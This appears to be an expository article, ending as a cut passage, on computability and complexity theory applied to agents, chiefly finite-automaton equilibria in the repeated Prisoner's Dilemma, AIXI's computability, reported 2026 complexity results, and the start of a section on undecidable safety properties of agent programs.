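# Computability and Complexity Theory in Formal Models of Intelligent Agents

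## Computability, complexity and the formal notion of an agent

Computability theory is the study of which problems a program can solve, and complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory the solvable ones take. Both matter to theories of rational behaviour, which usually describe the best choice an agent could make but not how the agent would find it. If the agent is a machine, finding the best choice takes computation, and in some cases no program can find it. Game theorists, logicians and computer scientists have therefore used the two theories to model players with small memories, learners with unlimited computing power, and reasoners who try to predict one another. These models differ considerably but share a small set of definitions and proofs.

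### Agents, environments and programs

In this literature, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a thermostat. The environment is whatever receives the agent's actions and returns observations, often with a numerical reward that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent and the environment take turns, and the history is the record of all actions, observations and any rewards so far.

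Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, defined an environment by a set of states that includes a starting state, a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a filter that determines how much of the state the agent perceives. The filter is needed because agents seldom see everything. A poker player, for example, sees only one hand of cards and the bets. These environments are deterministic, whereas Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, let the environment respond at random and included a reward in each percept.

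An agent function maps each possible history to an action. Game theorists call it a strategy, and reinforcement learning researchers call it a policy. An agent program is a program that produces an agent function when run on a particular machine. The program receives one observation at a time, updates its memory and outputs an action, so it must store in memory anything it uses from earlier in the history.

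Russell and Subramanian distinguish computable agent functions, for which some program eventually gives the right output, from feasible ones, for which some program on the given machine gives the right output at the right moment. Far fewer functions are feasible than computable. For example, a chess program that searches the whole tree of possible games would find the best move in any position if it had enough time. On a real computer under tournament rules, its time would run out long before the search ended, so the agent function it actually produces is one that never makes a move, and the program loses on time.

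A counting argument shows that most agent functions are not computable. Suppose that at every step an agent receives one of two observations and picks one of two actions. Over n steps it may have to choose at any of 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 histories. (Its past actions don't add to the count, since the observations and the agent function determine them.) With two options at each history, there are 2^(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2) agent functions. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory, the example that Russell and Subramanian use, can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, so the agent functions outnumber the programs once n reaches 26.

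Even with unlimited memory and no limit on program length, some agent functions have no program. Each program is a finite text, so one can arrange all programs in an infinite list p₁, p₂, p₃, …, and all finite histories in another, h₁, h₂, h₃, …. One can then define an agent function d that, at each history hᵢ, takes a different action from the one program pᵢ takes there (or any action, if pᵢ never answers). Since d differs from every program on the list in at least one place, no program implements it. This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. The set of agent functions that have programs is countable, while the set of all agent functions is uncountable. If someone chose an agent function by flipping a coin at each history, the probability of getting one with a program would be zero.

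A program can compute any finite table of histories and actions by storing the table. Leike and Hutter point out that only finitely many policies differ within an agent's fixed lifetime, so the best one can be stored in finitely many bits and is computable, whether or not anybody knows which it is. Questions of computability are therefore nontrivial only when a single program must handle unboundedly many cases, such as every possible lifetime.

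### Finite automata and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The simplest agent programs have a fixed amount of memory. A Moore machine is a finite automaton with a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state. The current state fixes the machine's output, and the current state together with the input fixes the next state. Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for repeated games, cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's last move. It needs two states:

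| State | Action | Next state if the other player cooperates | Next state if the other player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |

The game in question is usually the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets R (the reward), and if both defect, each gets P (the punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, and for repeated play theorists usually add 2R > T + S, so that taking turns at exploiting each other does not beat steady cooperation. With the common values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the payoffs are:

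| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, since T > R and P > S. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

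Repeating the game allows richer strategies. Over five rounds, two tit-for-tat machines earn 15 points each. Against a machine that always defects, tit-for-tat loses the first round and draws the rest, scoring 4 points to its opponent's 9. Two tit-for-tat machines are not in equilibrium if the players know the game lasts exactly five rounds and may use any strategy, because one player could earn 17 points by cooperating for four rounds and defecting in the last. No two-state machine can carry out this plan, since it requires counting to five.

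A Moore machine cannot follow some simple strategies, however many states it has. One example is "cooperate as long as the other player has cooperated at least as often as he or she has defected". Suppose a machine with n states followed this strategy. The other player could start with anywhere from 0 to n defections in a row. That makes n + 1 cases, so two different numbers of defections, i and a larger number j, must leave the machine in the same state. If the other player then cooperates i times, the machine should cooperate after the i defections and defect after the j defections, but it can't do both because it is in the same state in each case. An agent that follows this strategy therefore needs memory that can grow.

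### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine is a finite automaton with unlimited memory in the form of a tape divided into squares, each of which holds one symbol. At each step the machine reads the symbol in the current square. That symbol and the current state determine what the machine writes there, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state comes next. The machine stops when it reaches certain states. Alan Turing introduced the device in 1936, and every general-purpose programming language since then can compute exactly the same functions, given enough memory. Most theorists accept that no mechanical procedure can compute any others, a claim called the Church–Turing thesis. "Program" can therefore stand for "Turing machine" in what follows. Because a program is a text, it can take another program, or a copy of itself, as input.

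A problem is decidable if some program that always halts answers it correctly on every input. The halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program p halts on a given input x, is undecidable. If some program H decided it, one could write another program, D, that takes the text of a program p and uses H to determine whether p halts when run on its own text. If H answers yes, D loops forever, and if H answers no, D halts. But if D halts when run on its own text, H answered that it does not, and if D loops, H answered that it halts. H is wrong in either case, so no program decides the halting problem.

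The halting problem gives a specific agent function that no program implements, whereas the counting argument shows only that such functions exist. Suppose an agent's observations spell out the text of a program, and the correct final action is "yes" if that program halts when run on its own text and "no" otherwise. Every history then has a correct action, but no agent program takes the correct action at every history.

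Henry Rice extended the result in the early 1950s to nearly every question about what a program does. Rice's theorem concerns properties of the function that a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives on which inputs. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. "Outputs 0 on some input" is a property of this kind and is therefore undecidable. "Has fewer than a thousand lines" concerns the program's text, and "halts on input 7 within a hundred steps" concerns its running time, so the theorem applies to neither, and both are easy to decide. The theorem also does not rule out a program that decides the question correctly for a restricted class of programs, such as Moore machines.

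### Oracles, anytime algorithms and the arithmetical hierarchy

Some undecidable problems are harder than others. If a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm this, but if it never halts, running it will not establish that. Some functions with numerical values can similarly be approximated from only one side. A function is lower semicomputable if some program produces, for each input, a series of rising estimates that converges to the correct value, and upper semicomputable if the estimates fall towards it. For example, the probability that a program halts when its input is an endless series of coin flips is lower semicomputable. A second program can simulate the first on more and more series of flips, for longer and longer, and add up the probability of those on which it has halted. The total never decreases and approaches the true value, but the simulation provides no way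 to tell how far below that value it still is.

A function is limit-computable if its estimates can move both up and down but eventually converge to the correct value. Leike and Hutter compare the program that produces the estimates to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to correct after a long enough run, but the user does not know how long that is. For example, suppose the question is whether program p halts while program q runs forever. The first guess is "no". It changes to "yes" if p halts while q is still running, and back to "no" if q later halts. The guess changes at most twice and ends up right, but an observer may not be able to tell whether the last change has happened.

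Theorists use oracles to measure how far a problem lies beyond computation. An oracle is an imagined device that answers any question of a fixed kind in one step. A program with a halting oracle can solve the halting problem for ordinary programs, but not for programs that have the same oracle, because the proof about H and D still holds when every program in it can consult the oracle. A stronger oracle solves that problem, but programs with the stronger oracle have a halting problem that they cannot solve either, and so on without end.

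The arithmetical hierarchy expresses the same ranking of problems in terms of logic. It describes each problem by a decidable relation, such as "p halts on x within t steps", with quantifiers in front of it. A problem is in Σₙ if it can be stated with n alternating quantifiers starting with "there exists", and in Πₙ if it can be stated with n starting with "for all". It is in Δₙ if it is in both. Consecutive quantifiers of the same type count as one.

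| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ₁ (decidable) | no unbounded quantifier needed | Does p halt on x within t steps? |
| Σ₁ | there exists | Does p halt on x? |
| Π₁ | for all | Does p run forever on x? |
| Δ₂ (limit-computable) | both Σ₂ and Π₂ | Does p halt while q runs forever? |
| Σ₂ | there exists, for all | Does p halt on only finitely many inputs? |
| Π₂ | for all, there exists | Does p halt on every input? |

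If the inputs in the Π₂ example are histories and the outputs are actions, the question is whether a program implements an agent function, meaning that it eventually produces an action at every history. Emil Post proved that the two hierarchies coincide. A problem is in Σₙ exactly when a program with an oracle for the hardest problems in Σₙ₋₁ can confirm every "yes". As Leike and Hutter note, Δ₂ is the highest level that an ordinary program can approach by successive guesses. Problems above it require some form of halting oracle.

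Theorists use reductions to show that a problem belongs no lower than a certain level. A reduction from problem B to problem A is a computable way of turning each question of B into a question of A with the same answer. Anyone who could solve A could then solve B, so A is at least as hard as B. For example, given a program p and an input x, one can write a program p′ that ignores its own input and runs p on x. Then p′ halts on every input exactly when p halts on x, so this construction reduces the halting problem to the Π₂ example in the table. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class.

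### Complexity classes

A decidable problem can still take too long to solve in practice. At a billion steps per second, a program that takes n³ steps on an input of size n finishes in a thousandth of a second when n is 100, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about forty trillion years. Complexity theory mainly distinguishes running times that grow polynomially with input length from those that grow faster. Reductions in this setting must also run in polynomial time.

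P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program solves in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Lance Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying all possible groups. This problem is NP-complete when the size of the group is part of the input. 3-SAT is also NP-complete. It asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of clauses with three variables each. Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to these two, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all.

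PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical complete problem is to decide whether the first player can force a win in a game of limited length. The question alternates quantifiers as in the arithmetical hierarchy (is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a move…), but over finitely many options. Polynomial memory is enough because a program can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for the next. NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which the certificate may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time. Its complete problems often involve a huge object with a short description. For example, the input may be a small circuit that computes whether any two given members of a huge social network are friends.

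P is within NP, NP within PSPACE, and PSPACE within NEXP. Mathematicians have proved that NP and NEXP differ, so a NEXP-hard problem has no polynomial-time solution, without any further assumption. A proof that a task for an agent is NP-hard is weaker, because it rules out a fast general method only if P and NP differ.

Nobody has published a proof of that either way as of early December 2026, though AI systems settled several neighbouring questions that autumn. In October, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT on n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n and which also counts the solutions. On November 23 both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It concerns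 the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant without its minus signs. The determinant needs only polynomially many additions and multiplications, but the permanent, as Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), needs more than any polynomial number.

Neither result resolves P versus NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October result and raised it to 96% after the November one. Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity on December 3, also believed the classes differ and did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported talk of unpublished breakthroughs, but rumours are no reason to consider the question settled.

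The October result also shows how little a statement about growth rates may imply for inputs of ordinary size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the parameters of OpenAI's algorithm that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. The speed-up also does not extend to the rest of NP. Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

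Another gap between theorem and practice is that worst-case hardness does not imply average-case hardness. NP-hardness is worst-case, meaning that if P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, which may be rare and contrived. Average-case hardness is relative to a probability distribution over inputs, and requires that every fast algorithm fail on a substantial share of them. For example, it is NP-complete to decide whether the nodes of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected nodes match, but the problem is usually easy on random networks. A random network of 50 nodes, with each pair connected with probability one half, contains on average about 3,600 groups of four nodes that are all connected to one another. Any one of these groups makes three colours insufficient, and a program can find one almost at once.

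Experience with NP-complete problems supports the same conclusion. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that algorithms have improved so much that people who do not look for hard instances will rarely meet one they cannot solve. This is an informal observation about problems that arise in practice. It does not reassure an agent whose opponent chooses the instances, and cryptography depends on problems for which randomly generated instances are hard.

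### Two uses of the theory

Theorists apply computability and complexity theory to agents partly to show that some ideals of rationality are unattainable. The classical ideal is the agent function with the highest expected value among all agent functions, and Russell and Subramanian argued that no possible program implements it in chess under tournament rules. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI, an ideal learning agent that weighs all computable hypotheses about its environment, is not even limit-computable. Such proofs can also show what makes an ideal unattainable. Part of the difficulty with AIXI is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and it is hard to establish that they are tied, even though either would be an acceptable choice.

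Knowing the obstacle also helps in defining a better ideal for limited machines. An agent that may settle for epsilon-optimal behaviour, meaning a value within a chosen small margin of the best possible, no longer has to detect ties, and Leike and Hutter used this to construct a limit-computable version of AIXI. They hold that any ideal of a perfect agent ought to be limit-computable, because one that no program can approach is useless as a guide to practical research. This view assumes that an ideal should guide research, so someone who wants only a standard for comparing agents could reject it.

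Russell and Subramanian proposed a standard called bounded optimality, which a program meets if it is the best that a given machine can run, even if it does not implement the best of all agent functions. This standard is attainable by definition. For example, among the 2^(2²⁶) programs that fit into eight megabytes, at least one has the highest expected score against a given population of chess players, though Russell and Subramanian did not identify it.

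## Agents with finite memory in repeated games

In the five-round game described earlier, a player facing tit-for-tat gains by defecting in the last round, when no retaliation can follow. If both players reason this way, both will defect in the fifth round whatever happened before it. Neither then has anything to lose by defecting in the fourth, and the same holds for the third, the second and the first, so they never cooperate. Game theorists call this argument backward induction.

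The conclusion holds for every Nash equilibrium of a game with a known number of rounds. If some equilibrium involved cooperation, there would be a last round in which either player cooperates. A player who cooperates in that round could instead defect from then on. This would raise the player's payoff in that round and still give at least P, the payoff from mutual defection, in every later round, so the strategies would not be in equilibrium. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, two players in equilibrium get 100 points each over 100 rounds, although steady cooperation would give each 300.

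Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that the players could rationally cooperate if the number of rounds were infinite or unknown to them. People also cooperate to some extent in experiments with a known last round, and Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* calls the contrast with the theorem striking. But the theorem lets players choose among all strategies, including ones that nobody could write down. A count like the one for agent functions shows that the number of strategies for 100 rounds has about 4 × 10²⁹ digits. Robert Aumann suggested in 1981 that theorists consider only strategies that a finite automaton can carry out, and this restriction changes the equilibria.

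### Machines too small to count the rounds

Grim trigger is a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. It needs two states. Suppose that two players meet for 100 rounds, that each may use any Moore machine with at most 99 states, and that both choose grim trigger. Each earns 300 points. The only way to earn more is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the hundredth, which gives 302. (Defecting for the first time in round 99 gives 98 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 300, and defecting earlier gives less.)

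A machine needs 100 states to cooperate for 99 rounds and then defect in the hundredth. While both players cooperate, it receives the same input every round, so if it repeated a state, it would loop through cooperating states forever. Its first 99 states must therefore all differ, and it needs one more in which to defect. The permitted machines have fewer than 100 states, so none can make this profitable deviation, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

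The choice of grim trigger matters here because tit-for-tat forgives defection, which a 50-state machine can exploit with these payoffs. The machine cooperates 49 times, defects, cooperates through one round of retaliation, reuses its states to cooperate 48 more times, and defects in the last round, for a total payoff of 301.

A limit just below the number of rounds is also rather special, since one more state would allow a player to defect at the end. Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) showed that much looser limits are enough. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds n is large enough and each player's limit on states is between n^(1/k) and n^k, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from steady cooperation. The players use mixed strategies in this equilibrium, choosing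 their machines at random. With k = 3, the machines may have up to n^3 states, far more than they need to count the rounds.

Cooperation survives because the players need so many of their states to handle messages that they have too few left to count the rounds. Rubinstein (1998) explains the construction in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*. At the start, the players exchange randomly chosen messages, coded as short sequences of cooperation and defection. Each player's machine must be able to repeat every possible message correctly. If both players repeat each other's message correctly, they cooperate for the rest of the game, and if either fails, they defect until the end.

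A player could free some states for counting by giving up the ability to answer some messages, but the expected loss exceeds the expected gain. In Rubinstein's simplified version of the game, each machine has B states, there are B − 2 possible messages, and the game lasts T rounds. Preparing to defect at the right moment after one particular message takes T − 1 states. This earns 2 extra points with probability 1/(B − 2), but with probability (T − 1)/(B − 2) the player receives a message that its machine can no longer answer and loses nearly all the benefit of cooperation. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, calls the opening sequence "a password to heaven".

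The construction fails when machines are large enough to remember everything relevant. According to Halpern's survey *Computer Science and Game Theory*, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1994 that if both players can use at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ states in an n-round game, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round. They also extended Neyman's positive result to limits that grow faster than any power of n but more slowly than an exponential function. Neyman's survey gives a more general theorem, in which only the smaller machine's limit must grow subexponentially and the other player's memory can be unlimited.

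| Limit on each player's states | Equilibria of the n-round game |
|---|---|
| 1 | Both players always defect |
| 2 to n − 1 | Two grim triggers can cooperate in every round |
| A fixed power of n | In long games, players can cooperate in nearly every round by using passwords |
| 2ⁿ⁻¹ or more | Both players defect in every round |

These theorems are less convincing as an explanation of why people cooperate. Halpern and Pass's *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) objects that the equilibrium strategies are complicated and require large machines. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly complains that cooperation comes from "exhausting" the machine with a demanding pattern of play. Rubinstein finds it artificial that players use their moves as a code. He also doubts that people would defect from the start even with all the time and talent they needed, because ordinary reasoning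 does not include induction from the last round. The theorems still hold for agents whose memory is this limited, but such agents must also somehow coordinate on the password equilibrium, since constant defection by both players remains an equilibrium under every limit in the table.

### Memory as a cost

In Neyman's model, players can use any number of states up to the limit without penalty. Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986) instead assumes a tiny penalty for maintaining each state. The game is repeated forever, and players care first about their long-run average payoff. If two machines earn the same average, players prefer the one with fewer states.

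If players did not care how many states their machines had, they could sustain any repeating pattern of moves that gives each of them an average of at least P, by threatening to defect forever if the other departed from it. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems. Even a slight preference for fewer states removes most of these equilibria. When two grim triggers play each other, neither defects, so neither machine enters its punishment state. Either player can delete that state and earn the same average with a one-state machine that always cooperates. But then the other player can switch to constant defection and average 5 points instead of 3. Two tit-for-tat machines fail for the same reason. Rubinstein compares the unused state to social institutions and human abilities that decay when nobody uses them regularly.

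A threat can remain in a machine that also uses the punishing state in normal play. Rubinstein (2021) gives an example with two states, Give and Take. In Give, the machine cooperates and then moves to Take. In Take, it defects, and it moves to Give only if the other player has just cooperated. If one player starts in Give and the other in Take, they alternate between exploiting and being exploited, each averaging 2.5 points. If a player refuses to give, the other machine stays in Take and gives nothing in return. Neither player can delete a state without lowering their own payoff.

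Another way to keep a punishment state is to use it at the beginning of the game. In a second example, each machine starts by defecting, begins to cooperate once it has seen the other defect, and returns to the first state if the other defects later. Two of these machines defect once and then cooperate forever. Rubinstein's example has T = 4, so a constant defector playing against this machine would alternate between 1 and 4 points and average 2.5. With T = 5 the constant defector averages 3, the same as a cooperator, and needs only one state. The two-state machine is then no longer part of an equilibrium, but a longer opening phase restores equilibrium.

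*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Abreu and Rubinstein, 1988) characterizes all such equilibria. The results hold for any players who prefer higher payoffs and fewer states, however they trade one against the other. In equilibrium, the two machines always have the same number of states, because a best response to a machine with m states only has to track that machine's state and so never needs more than m states. The players' actions also correspond one to one, so if one player takes the same action in two different rounds, the other player's action is also the same in those rounds.

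Rubinstein illustrates the correspondence with two paratroopers, one of whom must jump after counting to 100 and the other after counting to 101. The second does not need to count and can simply jump right after the first. Similarly, a player whose partner changes action at the right moment can use the change as a signal and needs no states to keep count. It follows that on any equilibrium path in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players' actions either match in every round or differ in every round.

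### How much a state may cost

Rubinstein's tie-breaking rule covers only costs too small to compete with payoffs. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, calculated how high the cost can rise before cooperation becomes impossible. In their model, a player's utility is the long-run average payoff minus λ for each state of the machine. Mutual cooperation is possible in a Nash equilibrium up to a cost equal to the maximum, over positive whole numbers N, of

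[N(R − P) − (T − R)] / [N(N + 1)].

The equilibrium uses a "password machine", which has N defecting states in a row followed by one cooperating state. It moves from each defecting state to the next if the other player defects, and it stays in the cooperating state as long as the other player cooperates. Any other input sends it back to the start. Two copies defect together for N rounds and then cooperate forever, which gives each player a utility of R − λ(N + 1).

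To check that this is an equilibrium, we first consider a player who switches to a machine with at most N states. This machine can't enter the cooperative phase and stay in it. It would have to defect N times, receiving the same input each time, and then cooperate, which takes N + 1 different states for the reason given in the 100-round example. The player's best option is then constant defection, which needs one state. Against the password machine, constant defection earns P for N rounds and T in the next, and then the cycle repeats. The utility is (NP + T)/(N + 1) − λ. Requiring this to be at most R − λ(N + 1) and solving for λ gives the formula.

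A larger machine does not help either. The highest average any response can reach is the greater of R and (NP + T)/(N + 1), and R is at least as great as the second value whenever the formula gives a nonnegative number. Extra states would therefore add cost without raising the average payoff.

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the formula becomes (2N − 2)/[N(N + 1)]:

| Password length N | States | Average of a constant defector | Highest cost per state |
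|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.33 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.67 | 0.27 |

A longer password makes constant defection less attractive but takes more states. Passwords of two and three defections are equally good, and both do better than constant defection when each state reduces utility by less than 1/3. If each state reduces utility by 0.2, the three-state machine has a utility of 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, compared with about 2.13 for constant defection. If the reduction is 0.4, the figures are 1.8 and 1.93, so both players would rather defect.

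Muhammad and Joseph also proved that constant defection earns at least as much against a machine in any cooperative equilibrium as it does against a password machine of the same size. They used Abreu and Rubinstein's results to show that, when each machine in the equilibrium has n states, a constant defector meets a cooperating state at least once every n rounds after play has settled into a cycle.

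Cooperation fails at every positive cost, however, if players can replace their machines during the game. Rubinstein (1986) required that no player want to switch machines at any point of play, a condition called semi-perfect equilibrium. Once two password machines have started to cooperate, they no longer use their defecting states. A player who could switch machines would then keep only the cooperating state and lose the ability to punish, so the other player could exploit them by defecting. The Nash result therefore applies to agents that must keep the program they started with.

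The Give and Take machines don't have this weakness, because they visit both of their states in every cycle. With the same payoffs, they remain in equilibrium under either condition up to a cost of 1 per state, three times the threshold for mutual cooperation. Above a cost of R − P = 2, constant defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Muhammad and Joseph conjecture that this is also true between 1 and 2. They searched all pairs of machines with up to two states and some with three, for five sets of payoffs, and found no counterexample, but they have no proof for larger machines.

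### Finding and running the machine

The number of states measures how much an agent remembers, not how hard it is to find a good machine, a difficulty Rubinstein explicitly set aside in his 1986 paper. In his 1998 book, he admits that players in these models face a harder problem than players in the ordinary repeated game, since they have to weigh simplicity as well as payoff. He does not consider this peculiar, because people often think hard about which simple rule to follow.

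The problem's difficulty depends on what the player knows. It is easy against a single known machine. One can draw the opponent's machine as a graph, with a node for each state and an arrow for each action the player could take there, labelled with the resulting payoff. The best response goes to the cycle with the highest average payoff and repeats it forever. For example, against a password machine with N = 2, cooperating in the final state forms one cycle, with an average payoff of 3, and defecting three times forms another, with an average of (1 + 1 + 5)/3. Standard algorithms find the best cycle in polynomial time.

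Itzhak Gilboa studied the complexity of this problem in 1988. The graph method extends to several opponents if each node represents a combination of their states, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of opponents, so ten opponents with ten states each have ten billion combinations.

Uncertainty about a single opponent causes similar difficulty. *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990) considers a player who knows only the probability that the opponent chose each machine. Finding a best response is then not a polynomial problem, and neither is checking whether a given machine is one. Both become polynomial if the number of machines the opponent might be using is known in advance. Neyman's password equilibria involve random choices among a great many machines, so players would have to solve the harder kind of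 problem to find them.

The number of states can also be a misleading measure of the memory a strategy needs. An automaton that counts to a million needs a million states, but a computer can store the count in 20 bits, because 20 bits have 2²⁰ possible settings. By the same conversion, the 2⁹⁹ states that rule out cooperation in a 100-round game amount to 99 bits. An ordinary computer has far more memory than that, so Neyman's theorem gives no reason to expect it to cooperate in a game of this length. The theorem is relevant only to agents with very little memory compared with the number of rounds.

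Other ways of measuring complexity lead to different equilibria. Banks and Sundaram (1990) showed that if players also care about the number of transitions between states, the only equilibrium left in the Prisoner's Dilemma is constant defection. In simulations of evolving populations, *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information* (1996) found that penalizing the size of machines destroyed cooperation, while penalizing how often they switch states did not. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, proved that if using more memory lowers a player's payoff but players can use mixed automata, the full range of folk-theorem payoffs returns. Whether a penalty on memory helps or harms cooperation therefore depends on exactly what it penalizes.

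Chen and Tang, in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, limit running time and storage directly instead of counting states. Halpern and Pass let computation of any kind reduce a player's utility.

### Players without a memory limit

Nimrod Megiddo and Avi Wigderson showed in 1986 that cooperation is possible in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when players use Turing machines with a limited number of states. Even with few states, a Turing machine can count very high because it can write on its tape, so one might expect such a player to defect in the last round.

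A limit on states can still matter because, for a fixed limit and a fixed set of tape symbols, there are only finitely many machines. Against grim trigger, each machine either never defects or defects for the first time in some particular round. Let L be the latest of these rounds. If the game lasts sufficiently longer than L, every machine that defects does so too early to profit, so two grim triggers are in equilibrium. The machines have enough tape to count to the last round, but their programs are too short to specify which round that is. L can be enormous even for small machines. It grows faster than any computable function of the number of states, since a machine can simulate another program and defect when that program halts.

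If program size is also unlimited, some computable strategies in an infinitely repeated game have best responses, but none that are computable. Knoblauch's *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1994) proved this for the Prisoner's Dilemma when players care about their long-run average payoff. Nachbar and Zame's *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996) proved it for a large class of games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, when later payoffs count for less.

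The proofs rely on a question that no program can answer. Some of the programs that halt when run on their own text output 0, and the others output something else. Suppose a program q always halted, and output 1 for every program of the first type and 0 for every program of the second. (For programs that run forever on their own text, it could output either.) If q outputs 0 when run on its own text, it is of the first type and should have output 1. If it outputs 1, it is of the second type and should have output 0. So q cannot exist.

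Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, combine this fact with punishments like those of grim trigger. A simple version for the Prisoner's Dilemma uses a strategy that always cooperates until something triggers a punishment:

1. Rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are test rounds. The other player's move in the ith test round counts as an answer to whether the ith program outputs 0 on its own text. Cooperation means "yes" and defection means "no".
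2. Between moves, the strategy runs all the programs tested so far for a limited number of steps, which it raises as the game goes on. If a program halts and the other player's answer turns out to be wrong, the strategy defects forever.
3. It also defects forever if the other player defects in any round that is not a test.

The strategy is computable, since it only has to run finitely many steps before each move. Test rounds are so rare that they don't affect the long-run average. A player with a halting oracle could answer every question correctly and average 3 points, the highest average possible against this strategy. If a program could avoid punishment forever, simulating its game against the strategy and reading off its answers would give the program q, which cannot exist. Every program that plays against the strategy therefore gives a wrong answer about some program that halts, and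 once the strategy discovers the error, the player can earn at most 1 point per round.

In this example, no program comes close to the best response. Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* strengthens Knoblauch's theorem in a similar way. It gives a polynomial-time strategy that has no eventually epsilon-optimal computable response, for any positive epsilon.

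Discounting makes the problem much less serious. If each round counts for 99% as much as the one before, all the rounds after the 619th together change a player's weighted average payoff by less than 0.01. A program that knows the opponent's strategy could simulate all 2⁶¹⁹ sequences of 619 moves, choose the best, and come within 0.01 of the optimum. Nachbar and Zame's theorem thus rules out an exact best response but not an arbitrarily good approximation. The approximation is computable in principle, but this method of computing it is far from feasible.

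Dargaj and Simonsen determined exactly which repeated games allow a computable strategy that has a best response but no computable one, when players care about long-run average payoffs. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold that player, if the player knows the opponent's move and responds as well as possible. If some outcome of a single round gives the player more than this, the opponent has such a strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minmax payoff is 1 and the highest payoff is 5, so the condition holds. If no outcome gives the player more, the player only has to run the opponent's strategy to predict its move in each round and respond to it.

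In almost every interesting game, therefore, there are opponents to which no program can respond optimally. An agent may never meet one, however. The strategy above is designed to set impossible tests, and Knoblauch's was not known to benefit the player who uses it. Nachbar and Zame's strategies are a more serious concern because they form equilibria, and Dargaj and Simonsen gave conditions under which the same happens with long-run average payoffs. Rubinstein nevertheless considers ordinary limits on time, machine size and observation a more important source of bounded rationality than uncomputability. If the opponent is a known Moore machine, a best response is always computable, and the graph method finds one.

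## Which properties of an agent's program can be decided

A player who knows that the opponent is a particular Moore machine can work out everything it will ever do. Someone checking an agent before using it may not be able to do this, because the agent could be any program. Suppose the operators of a chemical plant want to be sure that the agent that will run it will never open a certain valve. Rice's theorem implies that no program can determine, for every agent program, whether the agent will ever open that valve.

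### From a safety test to a halting test

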